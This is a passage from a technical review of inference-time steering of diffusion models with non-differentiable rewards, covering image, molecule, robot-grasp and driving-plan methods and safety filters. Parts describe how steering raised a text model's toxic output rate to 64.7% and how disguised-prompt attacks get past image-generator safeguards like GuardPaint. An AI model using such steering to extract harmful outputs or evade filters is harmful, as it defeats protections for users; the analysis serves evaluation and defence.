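| Hybrid-2 | Weights | 5 per update |
| Dai and colleagues | Starting noise, then a stochastic sampler's steps | About 16 finished images, plus some clean estimates |
| Nitanda and colleagues | The network's prediction at every step | 32 per step, 5,120 per image |
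| Dou and colleagues | The network's probabilities at every step | 20 per step |

### Three neighbours on the noise shell

The search by Dai and colleagues, called RTS, alternates between random and guided rounds. A random round starts from a noise vector z and creates three neighbours, each about 26 degrees away from z along the shell and in a random direction w. After scoring them, RTS adds up the directions, weighted by how much each neighbour gained or lost relative to z:

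g = Σ [(r(neighbour) − r(z)) / (sum of all four scores)] · w

In the guided round, RTS makes three new neighbours of z at the same angle. Their directions mix g, weighted at 70%, with the earlier random directions, weighted at 30%. If the best neighbour scores higher than z, it becomes the next starting point. Otherwise RTS draws fresh noise to avoid getting stuck in a bad place.

Three directions give little information about the true gradient. Even in 16,384 dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be about 0.014, and FLUX.1-dev, the main model in the tests, starts from noise with more dimensions than that. The guided round is better understood as a recombination of three directions, two of which may have done harm. The sign of the formula's denominator is another risk. RTS rescales g to length 1, so the denominator's size has no effect, but ImageReward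 scores can be negative, and if the four scores add up to less than zero, the formula as printed points toward lower scores.

Even so, RTS did well on prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Each method could run the FLUX network 1,000 times per image, enough to generate 20 finished images, and used ImageReward scores to guide its search.

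| Method | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.92 | 0.652 |
| Best-of-N | 1.32 | 0.710 |
| Zero-order search | 1.34 | 0.717 |
| RTS, starting noise only | 1.42 | 0.741 |
| RTS, complete | 1.47 | 0.754 |

The complete method uses 800 of the 1,000 network runs to search for the starting noise and the rest at six later steps, where it selects among unfinished samples. Removing the guided rounds from the search for the starting noise lowered ImageReward from 1.47 to 1.44 and GenEval from 0.754 to 0.732. The estimated direction therefore seems to help slightly, but Dai and colleagues report no error bars for this comparison.

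The settings were also tuned on GenEval with FLUX, which may favour RTS there. But RTS kept its lead on T2I-CompBench, which was not used for tuning. In a blind test, 20 volunteers chose its images 40% of the time, against 25% for the next best of the four methods.

### Smoothing a reward that has steps

A step function has no useful derivative, but its average over random perturbations does. Nitanda and colleagues use this average as the reward during generation:

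r_s(x) = average of r(x + sε)

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and s is the amount of smoothing. The zeroth-order formula estimates the gradient of r_s, so r itself doesn't need a gradient. The smoothing shrinks to zero by the end of sampling, at which point r_s equals the original reward.

Smoothing helps with a pass-or-fail filter when a blocked sample is close to the boundary. If the sample lies one smoothing width s from a flat boundary, 16% of the perturbed samples pass, and the directions of their perturbations indicate how to cross it. At two widths, 2.3% pass, so a batch of 32 has about an even chance of containing at least one that passes. At four widths, that chance falls to 0.1%. If the whole batch fails, the estimate contains no information. The experiments did not include a pass-or-fail filter.

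The sampler that uses this estimate goes through the noise levels more slowly than usual. At each step it follows the model's own prediction, adds a push along the estimated gradient and adds fresh noise. The slower pace gives the sample more time to adjust to the push and brings in more random directions. With a slowdown factor of 4, there are 160 steps, each with 32 scores. As Nitanda and colleagues write the update, the reward applies to the noisy, unfinished sample rather than to a clean estimate, so the scorer's inputs are even less like real pictures than those that made Hybrid-1 fail.

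They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four prompts and ten seeds each. The baselines used the ordinary sampler with the same number of steps and scores, and applied the estimated gradient either within each step or after it. Average aesthetic scores for the four prompts ranged from 6.06 to 6.70 with the slow sampler and from 5.98 to 6.34 with the better baseline. The slow sampler also had higher PickScores on every prompt, but higher CLIP scores on only two. At this strong guidance setting, the baselines' images began to lose coherence, while the slow sampler's did not.

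The method's samples provably approach the target p* as the slowdown increases, but the proof assumes the exact gradient of a smooth reward, so it doesn't cover gradients estimated from 32 scores. The experiments also didn't include best-of-N. The method's 160 network runs would produce only a few images by ordinary sampling, while its 5,120 scores would be enough to judge thousands, so the method makes sense only when scoring takes almost no compute.

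### Estimating through probabilities

Discrete diffusion models begin with a sequence of blanks and gradually fill them in. At each step, the network gives a probability for every possible symbol at every blank position. Although the symbols are discrete, the probabilities vary smoothly, and so does the expected reward of a sequence drawn from them. The policy gradient, a standard estimator from reinforcement learning, can estimate the gradient of this expected reward.

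The version by Dou and colleagues, GILC-PG, draws 20 complete sequences from the current probabilities and scores them. Each sequence gets an advantage A, its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The method then adjusts the logits, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities:

change in logits ∝ average of A · (gradient of the log-probability of the drawn sequence)

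For each position, this gradient is 1 − p for the symbol drawn and −p for every other symbol, where p is the symbol's probability. Suppose the network gives A, C, G and T probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at one position. One sequence has an A there and an advantage of +1, and another has a G and an advantage of −1. Multiplying each sequence's gradient by its advantage and averaging the two gives (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Adding this to the logits raises the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.56 and lowers that of G from 0.20 to 0.10.

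Each step runs the network only once and needs no backward pass. The dimension is also much smaller than for images, since a DNA sequence of 200 letters has only 800 logits. Dou and colleagues found that it helps to use more of the scores on early steps, when predictions of the final reward are least accurate.

The experiments compared GILC-PG with best-of-20 and with SVDD, which selects among 20 candidates at every step. A second version, GILC-DB, backpropagates through the reward. Separate predictors scored the results in the first three rows.

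| Task | Best-of-20 | SVDD | GILC-PG (scores only) | GILC-DB (reward gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: predicted activity | 3.73 | 4.84 | 5.21 | 7.04 |
| Proteins: stable and correctly folded | 54.7% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 82.4% |
| Molecules: error in heat capacity | 3.40 | 3.14 | 1.53 | 2.23 |
| Molecules: similarity to a target | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.31 | – |

The reward gradient gave a clear advantage for DNA and proteins. For molecules, GILC-PG had a smaller error than GILC-DB on all six properties tested, although the paper's text describes GILC-DB as the best overall. GILC-PG may have done better here because GILC-DB's gradient is also an approximation. GILC-DB scores discrete symbols but differentiates as though they were continuous mixtures, which can make its gradient misleading in cases where the policy gradient is not.

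The reward in the last row, which compares lists of structural features that a molecule either has or lacks, is the only one with no gradient at all. GILC-PG also beat the 0.27 reached by TFG-Flow, another method that needs only scores.

GILC-PG draws the symbol at each position independently, so a sequence drawn early on may combine symbols that the finished model would never put together. Dou and colleagues expect this to cause larger errors in natural language, where words depend heavily on one another.

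## Selecting among unfinished samples

Best-of-N finishes every image before scoring any of them, so it uses as much computation on the bad ones as on the good ones. A user who controls each denoising step can score samples while they are still unfinished, drop the poor ones and continue with the rest. This needs an open generator but no gradient, because the user only runs the network forwards and chooses which samples to keep. Scoring unfinished samples is difficult because judges are designed for finished pictures, and a half-finished sample is mostly noise.

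### Predicting the finished sample

Ideally, the user would know which rewards each unfinished sample can still lead to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, express this as a soft value function:

v(xₜ) = λ · log(average of exp(r(x₀)/λ) over the finished samples x₀ that xₜ can lead to)

Perfect steering would weight the candidates by exp(v/λ) at every step. The value v is higher than the average reward when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an unfinished sample has equal chances of ending with a reward of 0 or 1. Its average reward is 0.5, but its value is 0.62 at λ = 1 and 0.93 at λ = 0.1. When λ is small, a good chance of an excellent result affects the value more than the risk of a bad one.

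Computing v would require finishing every candidate many times. Practical methods usually finish each candidate at most once and score an estimate of the clean sample. There are two main ways to get this estimate.

The one-step average prediction is the x̂₀ that the sampler already computes at each step, roughly a blend of all the images the sample could become. If half of these images show a dog on the left and half show a dog on the right, the average shows two faint dogs. A judge that counts dogs will return two, although every finished image would contain one.

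The full deterministic completion continues from xₜ to the end without adding fresh noise, so the judge receives an ordinary picture with one dog in it. This takes many more runs of the network, and the picture is only one possible outcome, since the real sample will receive fresh noise on its remaining steps.

In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024) measured how far off the second kind of estimate can be. They compared the reward of a completion with the average reward of 200 images that a stochastic sampler finished from the same point. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the noise, which starts at about 14.6 and falls almost to zero.

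| Predictor | Time | Error at noise level 0.5 | At 3 | At 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion in 20 steps | 1.94 s | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Completion in 4 steps | 0.41 s | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Consistency model, 1 step | 0.18 s | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

A consistency model is a separate network that learns to jump from a noisy image to the end of its deterministic path in one step. The errors are standard deviations, apparently in points of aesthetic score. In another experiment, the aesthetic scores of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images had a standard deviation of 0.56, so an error of 0.40 at the start of sampling is large. These early steps, when the estimates are worst, determine the most important aspects of layout and subject. Completing the image in 4 steps instead of 20 loses little accuracy and takes about a fifth of the time.

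Some errors are harmless because selection depends only on differences between candidates. A blurry average prediction makes a smaller JPEG file than the finished picture will, but if every candidate's estimated size is too small by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. A shared error can, however, make a pass-or-fail filter useless. If blur hides the unsafe detail in every candidate, they all pass until the pictures sharpen.

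### Demon: adding good noise and subtracting bad noise

The method of Yeh and colleagues is called Demon, after the imaginary creature in physics that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. It works with the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at every step:

1. Draw K noise vectors, usually 16, and take the next step once with each.
2. Complete the K results deterministically and score the finished images.
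3. Give each noise vector a weight, b = tanh((R − R̄)/τ), where R is its score, R̄ the average score and τ the standard deviation of the scores. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.
4. Add up the weighted vectors, stretch or shrink the sum to the usual length of a noise vector, and take the real step with it.

Suppose K is 4 and the completed images score 6.2, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.6. The average is 5.9 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the weights are 0.87, −0.42, 0.42 and −0.87. The worst noise vector contributes as much as the best, but with its sign reversed. As in zeroth-order gradient estimation, reversing the sign works because the step is small enough that the opposite noise has the opposite effect.

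Mixing the noise vectors raises the reward more than picking the best one. A random vector's component in the direction that raises the reward fastest has mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the best of 16 vectors has a component of about 1.8. If the scores are exact and the noise affects the reward linearly, the mixture's component is nearly 4. The helpful components of the 16 vectors add up, while the rest point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so after rescaling, the gain from K vectors grows roughly as √K.

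Yeh and colleagues also tested a version with only positive weights, proportional to exp(R/τ), which keeps just the best vector when τ is very small. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 16 vectors at each of 64 steps, this version reached an aesthetic score of 7.11, compared with 7.55 for the tanh weights. The mixture's advantage is smaller than in the idealised calculation, as expected with noisy estimates.

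The tanh version of Demon has been proven to raise the reward, but the proof assumes that each completion's reward equals the average reward of the stochastic continuations from the same point. That assumption fails when a completion lands on a narrow peak of the reward, since most of the continuations will miss the peak. Demon is especially vulnerable to such overestimates because it gives the highest scores the largest weights. Adding less fresh noise makes the estimates more accurate, but it also leaves less noise to steer with.

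### Aesthetic scores and the reward-hacking claim

On prompts for common animals, Demon raised the average aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 6.72 in five minutes on a consumer graphics card. Replacing the 20-step completion with a consistency model allowed four times as many steps in the same five minutes and raised the score to 7.27. Best-of-N reached only about 6.5 after more than ten minutes and 800 scored images.

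The slower version of Demon is the better choice when the judge charges per image, because it used at most 256 scores (16 at each of 16 steps), while the faster version used up to 1,024, more than best-of-N. The score of 7.27 depends on adding a lot of fresh noise. With the method's noise setting cut to a fifth, the faster version scored 6.71. A larger run, with 64 noise vectors at each of 64 steps, scored 8.57 but took 79 minutes per image.

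Demon also led on PickScore, a preference score. With SDXL and 1,440 scores per image, its median PickScore over 20 prompts was 0.253, compared with 0.243 for the best of 1,440 independent samples. Demon took 180 minutes and best-of-N took 240.

Yeh and colleagues claim that Demon is more resistant to reward hacking because it does not backpropagate. As evidence, they optimise one score and check the others, comparing Demon with DOODL, which uses gradients to adjust the noise.

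| Method and score optimised, 18 minutes per image | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (5 seconds) | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.202 |
| Demon, aesthetic | 7.35 | −0.03 | 0.211 |
| Demon, ImageReward | 5.96 | 1.95 | 0.216 |
| Demon, four scores combined | 6.53 | 1.81 | 0.236 |
| Best-of-N, separate winner for each score | 6.32 | 1.69 | 0.218 |
| DOODL, aesthetic | 5.59 | −0.68 | 0.197 |

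DOODL lowered both of the scores it was not optimising, and Demon did not. But Demon's two extra points of aesthetic score came with no improvement in ImageReward, which also considers the prompt. This is weak support for the claim, and the two methods differ in much more than backpropagation, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. In a survey of 101 people, the images optimised for aesthetics also matched their prompts less well than those optimised for other scores.

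The combined score gave a better result. A single Demon image made with it beat the best-of-N winners on all four scores (the fourth was HPSv2), even though best-of-N could choose a different image for each score. The survey participants also preferred images made with the combined score to those from DOODL and the original model.

### Commercial VLMs and a person as judges

Demon can also work with choices instead of scores. Yeh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, two VLMs available only through paid services, and gave each a role, such as a teacher who needs an illustration for class. The VLMs were more reliable when choosing between two images than when picking the best 8 of 16, so the method roughly sorts the images using about 32 pairwise comparisons per step. Approximately the top half get a reward of +1, and the rest get −1.

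The experiment used four roles with one prompt each. PickScore, as an outside judge, split 100% among the original image and the two steered ones. For the researcher's prompt, the GPT-4o image got 69% and the original 9%. For the journalist's, the three images practically tied at 33%, 33% and 34%. The experiment shows that Demon can run on a closed judge's choices, but four prompts are too few to say how much it helps. The roles were also not part of PickScore's input, so its scores could not show whether an image suited a teacher better than a journalist.

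In the last experiment, one of the researchers supplied the rewards, aiming to make a picture resemble a reference picture of a cat. In each round, the researcher chose the preferred image from 16 completed ones. It received +1 and the others received −1. These rewards produce weights of about 1.0 for the chosen noise vector and −0.25 for each of the other 15, so the chosen vector contributes about half of the mixture's squared length.

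After ten rounds, the similarity to the reference picture had risen to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper gives the starting value as 0.594 in one place and 0.622 in another. The result comes from one picture steered by someone who knew the method, so it shows little more than that the procedure is possible. A user would have to look at 160 pictures to get one. Yeh and colleagues warn that people could select images with malicious intent, and they leave it to users to switch on the generator's safeguards.

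### Feynman-Kac steering: copying the promising samples

Demon develops one sample and chooses its noise. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feynman-Kac steering, named after a formula in probability theory, which develops several samples, called particles, at once. At chosen checkpoints, the method scores a clean estimate of every particle. It then uses the scores to draw a new set of particles at random from the old ones, with replacement, so that promising particles are likely to be copied and poor ones are likely to disappear.

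Suppose there are four unfinished samples with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the strength 1/λ is 5. Each sample's weight is e raised to five times its reward:

| Sample | Predicted reward | exp(5 × reward) | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 11% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.3 |

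The third sample gets 80% of the weight, and there is a 41% chance that all four new particles are copies of it. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

The effective sample size equals 4 when the four shares are equal and 1 when one sample has all the weight. Here it is 1.5, so the four samples carry about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones. At strength 1, it would be 3.7. If the estimate for the third sample was wrong, most of the population now consists of copies of a sample that was favored by mistake. Fresh noise in the remaining steps will make the copies differ in detail, but they may keep the same layout.

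With several checkpoints, the method must avoid counting the same reward more than once. Singhal and colleagues multiply a particle's chance of selection at each checkpoint by a number called a potential, and require that the potentials along a whole path multiply to exp(r(x₀)/λ). One way to do this is to reward only the change since the last checkpoint. If a particle's predicted rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and finally 0.5, then with λ = 0.2 the potentials are e^1.5, e^1.5 and e^−0.5, and they multiply to e^2.5, the correct value for a final reward of 0.5. Using the full predicted reward each time would give e^7, as if the final reward had been 1.4.

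Any potentials that satisfy the rule lead to the target p* when there are very many particles, but with few particles the choice of potentials matters because it determines how early the method commits to particular samples. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) applies the same rule to flow-matching models.

Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward to steer image generators and GenEval to test whether the images matched their prompts. With three particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) scored higher on GenEval than a fine-tuned SDXL (2.6 billion) and used less computation. GenEval doesn't use ImageReward, so the higher score reflects a real improvement in following prompts. Part of that improvement probably comes from having three images to choose from, which best-of-3 would also provide.

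The clearest evidence for steering samples before they are finished comes from a text diffusion model that produced toxic text 0.3% of the time. With eight particles and a toxicity score as the reward, the rate rose to 64.7%. Selecting the most toxic of eight finished, independent samples would have raised it to only about 2.4%. Singhal and colleagues suggest using such text to test language models and train them to reject toxic input. The experiment also shows that someone with an open generator can use the method to find harmful outputs that the model rarely produces.

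### When a filter rejects every sample

Feynman-Kac steering doesn't need a differentiable reward, but it can't favor any sample if all the rewards are equal. Suppose a safety filter blocks all four clean estimates, so that every reward is 0. Every weight is then exp(0) = 1, and every share is 25%. The effective sample size is 4, the highest possible value, even though every estimate was blocked. A high effective sample size shows that the scores are similar, which can happen when all of them are bad.

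Resampling when the scores are all the same reduces the population's variety without bringing it closer to an image that passes. Drawing four particles with replacement from four equally weighted ones keeps only 2.7 of the originals on average. A sensible implementation would skip resampling in this case.

The problem is more obvious if the filter is a strict constraint, with weight 1 for a pass and 0 for a block. When every sample is blocked, all the weights are zero, so the shares are 0/0 and the method has to stop or restart. Demon's weights also become 0/0, because the scores have no spread.

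If only one of the four estimates passes, its sample gets 98% of the weight at strength 5, and nearly all the new particles will be copies of it. This helps if the estimate is right. If it passed only because the picture was still too blurred to show the unsafe part, the method has discarded three samples in favour of one that will fail later. Checking later, when the estimates are more accurate, reduces this risk but leaves less time to change the image.

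### SVDD and CoDe: several continuations of one sample

Li and colleagues' method, SVDD, follows a single sample. At each step it draws M possible next versions, usually 5 to 20, estimates the value v of each and keeps one. In theory it should choose at random in proportion to exp(v/λ), but by default it keeps the version with the highest estimate, so it aims for the highest reward rather than the target p*.

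One version of SVDD scores the one-step average prediction and needs no training. Another uses many completed runs to train a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished sample, so it makes sense only if the same reward will be used often. Neither differentiates the reward, so SVDD can work with programs that simulate how a molecule binds to a protein, and with generators of DNA sequences. Generation takes about M times as long as usual, unless there is enough memory to process the M candidates in parallel.

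CoDe, the baseline in Goyal and colleagues' experiments with estimated gradients, works like SVDD but runs each candidate for a block of several steps before selecting. This gives the candidates time to diverge and requires fewer scores. With 4 candidates and 50 steps, SVDD needs 200 scores, while CoDe with blocks of five steps needs 40.

| Method | What competes | When it selects | What continues |
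|---|---|---|---|
| Demon | Noise vectors for one step | At each step until little noise is left | A mixture of all of them |
| SVDD | Next versions of one sample | At each step | The best one |
| CoDe | Longer continuations of one sample | After each block of steps | The best one |
| Feynman-Kac steering | Separate samples | At chosen checkpoints | Random copies, mostly of the better ones |

SVDD does well where high rewards rarely occur by chance. It clearly beat best-of-20 in Dou and colleagues' DNA tests, and on images it came close to evolutionary search at similar runtime. CoDe improved JPEG size much more than the aesthetic score.

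Singhal and colleagues criticise SVDD for reducing diversity, since all its candidates descend from the same parent at every step. This also means that selecting the wrong candidate at the first step eliminates the alternatives, whereas Feynman-Kac steering can keep several different samples until the estimates improve. Feynman-Kac steering loses this advantage at high strengths, as the 80% share in the example shows.

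### Grasping an object without touching a forbidden part

*Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies Feynman-Kac steering to a simulated robot hand. The instructions combine a request with a prohibition, such as grasping a mug without touching its handle. Existing models handle the prohibition badly, and even DextER, the strongest of them, touched the forbidden part in 57.9% of cases. This is probably because only 5 of the 49,433 instructions in its training data forbade touching a part, so it learned to treat any part named in an instruction as a place to grasp.

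The new system never sees a prohibition during training either. It handles one in five stages:

1. A language model rewrites the instruction without the prohibition and names the forbidden part. Another model finds that part on a 3D scan of the object.
2. A flow-matching generator starts 16 grasps from noise. Each consists of a hand position and up to eight points where the hand will touch the object.
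3. At each of 25 steps, the system predicts the final contact points with a one-step estimate. If they are within 50 mm of the forbidden part, it uses a form of classifier-free guidance to push them away.
4. At steps 10 and 20, it resamples the 16 grasps according to a score.
5. At the end, it checks the full shape of each hand against the forbidden region and selects one grasp.

The score used for resampling lies between 0 and 1:

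Φ = ½ · (clearance from the forbidden part, up to 20 mm) / 20 mm + ½ · (1 − (distance from the object, up to 30 mm) / 30 mm)

A grasp that touches the object and stays 20 mm away from the forbidden part scores 1, while one with only 5 mm of clearance scores 0.625. At the strength of 20 that Kim and colleagues use, the first grasp gets about 1,800 times the weight of the second. But a grasp that breaks the rule by touching the forbidden part scores 0.5, the same as one that misses the object by 30 mm.

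Resampling also uses the highest score a grasp has received at any checkpoint so far. This protects good grasps from a single bad estimate, but a grasp that looked safe at step 10 keeps that score even if it is moving toward a knife's blade at step 20. Enforcing the constraint therefore depends on the final check, which still returns the least bad grasp if none is acceptable.

The tests covered 2,793 instructions. A violation means that the hand came within 4 mm of the forbidden part. A grasp counts as stable only if it held in a physics simulation without a violation.

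| Method | Violations | Stable grasps |
|---|---|---|
| DextER, original instruction, one grasp | 57.9% | 22.4% |
| DextER, rewritten instruction, best of 16 | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| New generator, best of 16 | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| With guidance | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| With guidance and resampling, deterministic sampler | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| With guidance and resampling, stochastic sampler | 17.2% | 38.7% |

Steering, added last, accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of the fall in violation rate from 57.9% to 17.2% that Kim and colleagues emphasise. Rewriting the instruction and choosing among 16 finished grasps removed 28 points, and the new generator removed another 10. When they repeated the complete method, the violation rate varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the improvement from steering could be chance.

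The experiment gives much better evidence about copying. With a deterministic sampler, two copies of a grasp receive the same inputs at every later step and remain identical. The 16 grasps collapsed to between two and five different ones, and violations rose to 28.3%, well above the rate without steering. Adding fresh noise at every step, with the correction from *Feynman-Kac-Flow* that keeps the overall distribution unchanged, separated the copies and lowered the rate to 17.2%, a drop of 11 points that is far too large to be chance.

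A violation rate of 17% is still much too high for a rule such as never touching the blade. The figures also give each kind of object equal weight, although mugs, on which performance was better, made up 64% of the cases. When every case counts equally, the violation rate fell from 7.7% without steering to 6.9% with it.

The rate could be higher in real use, because the results leave out 50 further test cases in which the system failed to locate the forbidden part and steering had nothing to avoid. If an instruction forbids several parts, the system enforces only the first. Kim and colleagues tested single objects in simulation and have not yet used a physical robot.

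### GuardPaint: repainting unsafe regions during generation

The methods so far discard a sample that is going wrong, but in *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) try to repair it. Their system examines the picture near the end of generation, repaints the region that looks unsafe and lets generation continue, so the user gets a changed picture instead of a refusal.

GuardPaint decodes the unfinished sample rather than an estimate of the clean image, so it can't check the picture until it is recognisable, after about 70–80% of the steps. The recommended setting checks only the last two steps. InGuard checks halfway through, so it saves more computation when a check stops generation.

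A classifier called the auditor classifies the picture as safe, containing nudity or containing violence, and produces a map of where the problem seems to be. GuardPaint's initial mask is the 15% of the picture with the highest values on this map, with softened edges. Because the percentage is fixed, the initial mask covers about the same area whether the unsafe part is a small wound or most of the image.

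A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned to fill such regions with harmless content, then makes five repaints with different settings. The auditor scores them as follows:

u = (gain in safety − 0.01, or 0 if this is negative) × confidence that the unsafe content is gone

The score is zero if the repaint has visible flaws or no longer matches the prompt well enough. Suppose the original picture has a safety score of 0.30. A repaint that scores 0.80 for safety, passes both checks and has a confidence of 0.9 gets u = 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.44. Another repaint scores 0.95 for safety but matches the prompt too poorly, so it gets 0 and the first ranks higher.

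The check against the prompt is a problem when the prompt asks for something unsafe, because a safer picture will match it less well. If all five repaints score zero, GuardPaint keeps the picture it had flagged. Dhoot and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that repairs never make the picture worse by the auditor's measure. It would be better for a safety system to refuse the request than to return a flagged picture.

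GuardPaint has to put the winning repaint back into an unfinished, noisy sample. With SD 1.5 and SDXL, it adjusts a text embedding for ten gradient steps so that the generator's own prediction matches the repaint. Selecting a repaint doesn't require a gradient of the safety score, but this adjustment requires the generator's weights and a backward pass through the network. With flow-matching models, GuardPaint instead adds the appropriate amount of noise to the repaint. These models sometimes partly undid early repairs and left blurred patches.

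The tests used five published ways of disguising unsafe prompts. Dhoot and colleagues discuss these results:

| Generator and attack | Successful attacks without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| SD 1.5, SneakPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL, MMA | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev, SneakPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1-dev, MMA | 4.25% | 2.44% |

On SD 1.5, GuardPaint stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On SDXL it stopped a quarter, although the paper describes this as a reduction to "near zero". On FLUX.1-dev, SneakPrompt's success rate fell by only 15%. The figures without GuardPaint come from the benchmark's publication rather than from new runs, so small differences may be due to the setup, and the larger ones on SD 1.5 are more convincing.

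The auditor limits what the system can achieve. Measured against labels from another model, it classified 88% of test images correctly, but only 78% of those with nudity. It covers no harms other than nudity and violence. The auditor both finds the problem and chooses the repair, so an unsafe detail it cannot recognise will neither trigger a repaint nor count against one. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the auditor could design prompts to evade it, but they did not test this.

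Repairs slow down generation. On ten adversarial prompts, it took between 28 seconds per image on SD 1.5 and 145 seconds on FLUX.1-dev, depending partly on how many repairs the settings allowed. When the auditor accepts a harmless picture, only the check adds time, so most users would hardly notice a delay.

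## Keeping generated motion plans within safety limits

Diffusion models also generate motion, such as the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Some safety limits on motion are geometric. Given the positions and sizes of two cars, a program can compute whether they overlap, whereas an image classifier can only estimate whether a picture is violent. But the program's yes-or-no answer, like a safety filter's, provides no usable gradient to guide a search.

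### Diffusion-ES: evolving finished plans

Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-ES*, search for driving plans with an evolutionary algorithm. A plan gives the car's position and heading at 16 moments over the next eight seconds, or 48 numbers in all. The diffusion model has learned from recorded drives what such plans look like, but it receives no information about the road or the traffic. The search has five steps:

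1. Generate 128 plans from pure noise.
2. Simulate and score each plan.
3. Draw 128 plans at random with replacement, giving a plan with score R the weight exp(τR). A larger τ favours the best plans more strongly.
4. Mutate each drawn plan by adding a little noise and running the last few denoising steps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, then return the highest-scoring plan in the final population.

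The scoring program uses a controller to convert a plan into driving commands, then simulates the car's movement, assuming that all other traffic keeps its current velocity. It then applies the rules of nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. The controller and the rules have no usable gradient. A learned substitute would be hard to train because the recordings contain no serious violations.

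Evolutionary searches over the starting noise regenerate every candidate from the beginning. Diffusion-ES mutates finished plans instead, which takes much less computation. A new plan takes 100 denoising steps, while a mutation takes five in the first round and one in the last. The user needs access to the denoising steps because each mutation starts sampling partway through.

### Why mutated plans still look like driving

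Adding random numbers to the 16 positions would by itself make the car jump from side to side, but denoising removes most of this motion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, prove that an ideal denoiser moves a noisy point close to the nearest point in the set that the training data came from. If that set is bounded and convex, the distance between the denoiser's output and the exact nearest point is at most a constant times the noise level.

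Suppose a plan has only two numbers, and they are equal in every recorded plan. Noise turns the plan (3, 3) into (4, 1). If the data have mean zero and a variance of 9 along the line of equal numbers, and the noise has a variance of 1, the ideal denoiser moves (4, 1) to the nearest point with equal numbers, (2.5, 2.5), and multiplies that by 9/(9 + 1). The result, (2.25, 2.25), differs from the original plan, but its two numbers are still equal.

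The proof assumes a perfect denoiser and training data that faithfully represent the allowed plans, so it explains the mutation but doesn't guarantee that every result is drivable. A realistic plan can also be unsafe. Because the model doesn't take traffic into account, an ordinary lane change may end in a collision with another car, and only the score can prevent that.

A simpler lane-following task gives some evidence that the diffusion model helps. In 14 scenarios, Diffusion-ES had an average lane error of 0.61, compared with 2.34 and 3.29 for two searches that mutate plans without a diffusion model. Gradient guidance had an error of 1.22, even though this objective was differentiable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gradient is misleading when the plan is still noisy.

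### Driving results and newer planners

On Val14, a nuPlan test set with 14 types of scenario, Diffusion-ES used twenty rounds of evolutionary search and scored 92 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic could react. A diffusion model that saw the scene and planned without any search scored 50. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, also scored 92 by scoring a set of well-designed proposals once and taking the best. It builds these proposals from the centre line of the current lane.

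A full search took 5.85 seconds per plan, too slow for a simulator that requests one every half second. A reduced search with 32 plans, two rounds and ten denoising steps took 0.50 seconds and still scored 91.

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but the benchmark hardly penalises this. Yang and colleagues therefore added eight harder tasks, in which a language model turns an instruction into code that modifies the reward. On four of them, Diffusion-ES beat a version of PDM-Closed that could change lanes. However, some instructions change the inputs to the collision check. For "Car 20 will slow down", the example code halves that car's predicted speed. A plan can then pass the check and still cause a collision if Car 20 does not slow down.

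Newer planners have improved most on other tests. In *ExecDiffuser* (2026), PDM-Closed still scores 92.1 on reactive Val14, compared with about 87.1 for ExecDiffuser. Learned planners have come much closer to PDM-Closed without a search like Diffusion-ES's. *G2DP* (2026) lists 82.8 for Diffusion Planner and 83.3 for Flow Planner.

On harder scenarios with recorded traffic that does not react, PDM-Closed falls to 65.1 and Diffusion Planner scores 76.0. ExecDiffuser averages 85.6 over six settings, compared with 84.5 for PDM-Closed. *Mosaic* (2026) names another system, GIGAFLOW, as the best learned planner. Yang and colleagues did not run Diffusion-ES on the harder set, so its score of 92 is no longer good evidence that it is among the best planners.

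### Penalty, feasible-first ranking or rejection

A search can handle a safety limit in three ways:

- A penalty subtracts something from the score for each violation.
- A feasible-first ranking places every plan that meets the limit above every plan that breaks it. It orders the safe plans by score and the unsafe ones by the size of the violation.
- Rejection discards every plan that breaks the limit.

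Suppose a search has found three plans. Each plan's score is its progress, and its violation v is its overlap with another car in metres. The penalty is ρv², where ρ is the penalty weight. The plan selected at each value of ρ is in bold.

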